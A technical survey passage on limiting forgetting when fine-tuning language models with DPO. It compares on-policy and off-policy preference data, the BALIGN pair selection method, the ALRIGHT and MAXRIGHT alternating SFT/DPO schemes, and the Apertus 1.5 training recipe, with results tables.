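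A sparse change can still have broad effects. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix alters 0.1% of its entries but can affect every output. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO's updates to the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, so they were not confined to a few directions as LoRA's are.

Freezing the weights that DPO barely changes would probably not preserve more of a model's earlier behaviour than training every weight. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run and trained only the weights that had changed the first time, every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the full run.

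## Choosing and mixing the training data

Developers can also reduce forgetting by changing the training data, without changing the DPO loss or the optimiser. They can choose which model writes the responses, leave out risky pairs, or mix in examples from earlier training with the preference pairs.

### Who writes the responses

Sampling on-policy pairs, whose responses come from the model being trained, takes a lot of work if it continues throughout training, because a judge has to keep comparing new responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes an option that takes less work: generating one batch before training and mixing it with existing off-policy pairs.

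Off-policy responses can be very unlike the model's own. DPO may then have to change the model a lot to raise the probability of text it would almost never write. It may also have to suppress mistakes the model would never make, which teaches it little. The answers the model is most likely to give may also be missing from the data, so the loss does not directly control them.

Nguyen and colleagues explain how the source of the responses affects DPO's implicit restraint. Let $\delta=h_w-h_l$ be the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. While this gap is small, the loss on a pair is approximately

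$$\log2-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\delta+\frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\delta^2$$

The middle term favours a wider gap, and the last term penalises it. If the current policy generated both responses, the average gradient of the last term is proportional to the gradient of the KL penalty in RLHF. If the reference model generated them, this proportionality holds only near the start of training.

The difference is easiest to see in a simple model with a separate logit for each response. Training on on-policy pairs counters a rise in a response's probability in proportion to its current probability. With pairs sampled from the reference model, the effect is proportional to the response's original probability instead. Suppose a strange response rises from 0.1% to 20%. It would make up a fifth of on-policy samples but only a thousandth of the reference model's samples, so training on pairs from the reference model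 would barely counter the rise. Pairs from unrelated models might not contain the response at all.

The original DPO paper gives a partial remedy for cases where the SFT model that wrote the responses is not available. Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning on the chosen responses first and using the result as the reference. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* when they run DPO as the first stage. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) proposes a similar step for training small models on a larger model's reasoning, on the hypothesis that DPO may fail when the chosen responses are too unlikely under the small model. But this extra SFT can also cause forgetting, because it moves the model towards responses it did not write.

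### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Two studies from 2025 link on-policy data to less forgetting. Both mainly compared SFT with reinforcement learning, and neither tested DPO.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used GRPO for reinforcement learning, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that reinforcement learning and SFT could reach between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the new task with almost no loss on older ones. SFT could match that improvement only by losing earlier abilities, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

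The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting well. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. In the image experiment, three measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

On-policy training tends to find solutions close to the original model. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 40% and 10%, and wrong answers the other 50%. Sampling from the model and keeping only correct answers gives a mixture of 80% and 20%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this mixture has the smallest KL divergence from the original of any distribution without wrong answers, here $\log2\approx0.69$. If SFT data always gave the less common answer, the target distribution would be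 no more accurate, but its divergence would be $\log10\approx2.30$. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction-following (IFEval), knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). For SFT, they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They then measured the average loss in performance on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety tests. The table gives results for the larger models in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

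| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

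Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. The source of the responses is therefore the most likely explanation.

Forgetting also depends on how recently the responses were sampled. SFT on correct answers sampled once from the starting model still caused severe forgetting. When Chen and colleagues instead sampled new answers at the start of each epoch, two Qwen models matched or beat SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. This matters for DPO because developers often generate on-policy pairs only once, before training.

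The two studies disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, which means that KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, SFT on its own answers produced a smaller divergence than SFT on the larger model's answers (39 against 48), but performance on other tasks fell further (34.6 points against 28.9).

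### Does the result carry over to DPO?

One experiment in *RL's Razor* used SimPO, a preference loss similar to DPO but without a reference model, to train on correct and incorrect chemistry answers from outside sources. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Reinforcement learning on only the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, which also learns from the model's incorrect answers. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than whether training included incorrect ones. But Shenfeld and colleagues did not run SimPO on the model's own answers, so the experiment does not show that on-policy pairs reduce forgetting under a preference loss.

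Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CroCo*, tested DPO with on-policy pairs. They had each model write 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in English and six other European languages. A reward model scored the responses. The highest-scoring one became the chosen response, and the one closest to two standard deviations below the mean became the rejected one. This wide gap in scores probably helps avoid pairs of near-equivalent responses, which made refusal training backfire in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

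The next table gives the change in benchmark scores after training on all seven languages together, averaged over the languages.

| Training | Aya, 3B | EuroLLM, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the existing dataset and its translations | −7.5 | −6.3 |
| SFT on the model's own best responses | −7.4 | 0.0 |
| DPO on the model's own pairs | +0.1 | +0.4 |

DPO also raised reward. With a Qwen judge, the DPO models won 54% to 66% of comparisons with their starting models in these languages, after correction for length. With a second judge, the gains were smaller, and the Aya model was slightly behind its starting model in Danish and English.

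For Aya, SFT on its own responses did almost as much damage as SFT on the existing dataset, so on-policy data alone did not protect the model. But SFT's learning rate was 40 times DPO's, which could explain much of the difference between the two methods. Comparing on-policy and off-policy pairs within DPO is more useful. Off-policy pairs gave smaller gains but did not cause catastrophic forgetting either, so in this experiment the source of the pairs affected DPO's reward gain more than its retention.

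Making only the rejected responses on-policy can be harmful, as the damage to newly learned facts in Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment suggests.

### Selecting low-risk pairs

Developers can select the least harmful pairs from an existing dataset instead of generating new ones. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) introduces BALIGN, which gives each pair a three-part risk score.

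The first part uses the reference model's average log-probability per token for each response:

$$d=\frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

If $d$ is large and positive, the model already favours the chosen response, so training on the pair makes it drift while it learns little. If $d$ is large and negative, training has to reverse a strong preference. For Llama, the risk is $0.75d$ when $d$ is positive and $0.25|d|$ when it is negative. The second part is the difference in length between the two responses, because a large difference can make the margin reflect length more than quality. The third part is how much vocabulary the pair shares with a sample of general-ability data.

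BALIGN rescales each part to between 0 and 1, adds the parts together with an adjustable weight on the vocabulary part, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals. This selection needs at most one pass through the reference model. Ordinary DPO then trains on the selected pairs.

Kim and colleagues tested each measure separately by dividing a dataset into fifths and training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each fifth. When they divided the data by the reference model's preference, the loss of general ability rose from 0.08 points in the lowest-risk fifth to 3.48 in the highest-risk fifth. When they divided it by length, the loss rose from 0.38 to 2.19. Vocabulary overlap did not predict forgetting, which is evidence against their explanation that shared vocabulary makes preference updates interfere with general abilities. Pairs with more overlap did, however, produce smaller preference gains.

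The main experiment used the HH-RLHF dataset. Ability is the average score on five benchmarks covering knowledge, instruction-following, reasoning, coding and mathematics. Preference accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model assigns a higher log-probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one. Each table cell shows the loss of ability and then the gain in preference accuracy, both in percentage points.

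| Model and objective | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

BALIGN beat training on the full dataset on both measures in all four cases. But much of the improvement in retention came from training less. Training on 5% of the helpfulness pairs for the same number of epochs takes about 50 updates instead of 1,000. Training on a random 5% gave between 58% and 97% of BALIGN's reduction in forgetting.

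The selection itself made a clearer difference to preference accuracy, which rose by 1.5 to 4.9 points more than with random pairs. This accuracy depends only on the probabilities of fixed responses, so it does not show whether people would prefer the answers the models write. A fairer test of retention would compare BALIGN with training on the full dataset after the same number of updates, and judge new answers written by both models.

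### Replay and joint training

Replay means training again on data from an earlier stage. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT by mixing in pre-training text, and a developer using DPO can do the same with SFT examples. Replayed examples can cover tasks missing from the preference pairs, such as the routing labels in Yuan's study, whereas a retention term trains only on the chosen responses.

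Fernando and colleagues argue that running SFT and then DPO is worse than training on both together, because each stage optimises only its own loss. Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, the SFT loss is $\theta^2$ and the DPO loss is $(\theta-1)^2$. SFT followed by DPO ends at $\theta=1$, where the average of the two losses is 0.5. The average is only 0.25 at $\theta=0.5$, but further DPO training would keep $\theta$ at 1.

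They prove that for some datasets this kind of gap remains no matter how long each stage runs. The proof uses a simplified model and covers DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order. It shows only that such datasets exist, not that typical ones behave this way.

Their two methods alternate between the losses. ALRIGHT chooses at random, while MAXRIGHT picks the loss that is further from its best value.

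```
ALRIGHT, at each step:
    with probability q: update on preference pairs (DPO loss)
    otherwise:          update on SFT examples (SFT loss)

MAXRIGHT, at each step:
    a = q · (DPO loss − lowest achievable DPO loss)
    b = (1 − q) · (SFT loss − lowest achievable SFT loss)
    if a ≥ b: update on preference pairs
    otherwise: update on SFT examples
```

On average, ALRIGHT minimises $q$ times the DPO loss plus $1-q$ times the SFT loss. In the simplified model, this sum approaches its minimum as training continues. The practical version of MAXRIGHT compares the two losses only every ten steps to save time and memory.

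Fernando and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA on GPT-4's answers to general instructions and on preference pairs from HH-RLHF. The reference model was an SFT model, as in the usual order of SFT followed by DPO. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with the chosen responses in the preference data. For sequential training, the three values of $q$ correspond to using DPO for one, two and three of the four epochs.

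| Measure | Sequential | Both losses at every step | ALRIGHT | MAXRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, $q$ = 0.25 | 73.18 | 73.45 | 74.66 | 72.35 |
| MMLU, $q$ = 0.5 | 72.80 | 73.40 | 72.65 | 73.42 |
| MMLU, $q$ = 0.75 | 72.68 | 72.29 | 75.50 | 74.24 |
| Win rate, $q$ = 0.25 | 57.19 | 81.88 | 88.28 | 86.56 |
| Win rate, $q$ = 0.5 | 65.62 | 84.22 | 85.78 | 86.09 |
| Win rate, $q$ = 0.75 | 59.38 | 88.42 | 87.34 | 83.75 |

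Alternating raised the win rate by 20 to 31 points. MMLU scores rose in four of the six comparisons, by at most 2.8 points, and fell slightly in the other two.

The higher win rates may partly reflect better retention of the style learned in SFT. When asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequentially trained model began "Lures for fish. And stuff." ALRIGHT's model wrote a full paragraph, much like the GPT-4 answers in its SFT data. A GPT-4 judge may score that style higher, and the win rates do not correct for length. The joint methods also had an early-stopping rule, which the sequential runs lacked.

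Computing both losses at every step increased training time by up to 58%. Alternating between them added very little time, although MAXRIGHT needs two preliminary runs to estimate the lowest achievable losses. All the joint methods also need the SFT data, which is often private.

### Offline and online DPO in Apertus 1.5

*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose DPO data combined fixed and freshly sampled preference pairs. A group of Swiss public institutions developed the models, and both went through SFT and reinforcement learning before DPO.

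For offline DPO, the developers collected responses from 24 models, and a judge model scored them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a pair, giving about 246,000 pairs. For online DPO, the current policy generated 8 or 12 new responses to each prompt in a batch, and a smaller judge model scored them. The best and worst responses to each prompt formed a pair for the next update.

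The developers trained the 8-billion-parameter model with online DPO only. On the larger model, online DPO alone led to short and brittle answers, so they ran offline DPO first. The online stage took under 12 hours for each model, but for the larger one it used 144 computing nodes, 16 of them only for judging.

A test on the smaller model compared the two kinds of DPO from the same SFT checkpoint.

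| Instruction-following test | SFT model | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 80.2 | 80.0 | 86.1 |
| Multi-IF (several turns and languages) | 74.0 | 77.2 | 81.4 |

Online DPO did better on both tests. The judges and the settings for β also differed, so the source of the responses may not explain the whole gap. In *CroCo*, however, online training did not improve on pairs sampled once from the starting model. The results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from using the model's own responses, and less from sampling new ones during training.

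Neither Apertus model showed a general alignment tax. Over the whole preference stage, the average score on the developers' tests rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one, with gains in knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and safety. The larger model's AlpacaEval score rose from 25.9 to 59.4, while its instruction-following scores changed by no more than a point.

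During SFT on examples of up to 16,384 tokens, the smaller Apertus model's score on RULER, the long-document test, fell from 54.8 to 8.3 at the longest length. Xu and colleagues responded by adding a second SFT stage that included long examples, though about 69% of its data was still short, including text replayed from the first stage. The DPO data contained no long documents, images or audio, so developers who follow this recipe should retest the model on all three after DPO.
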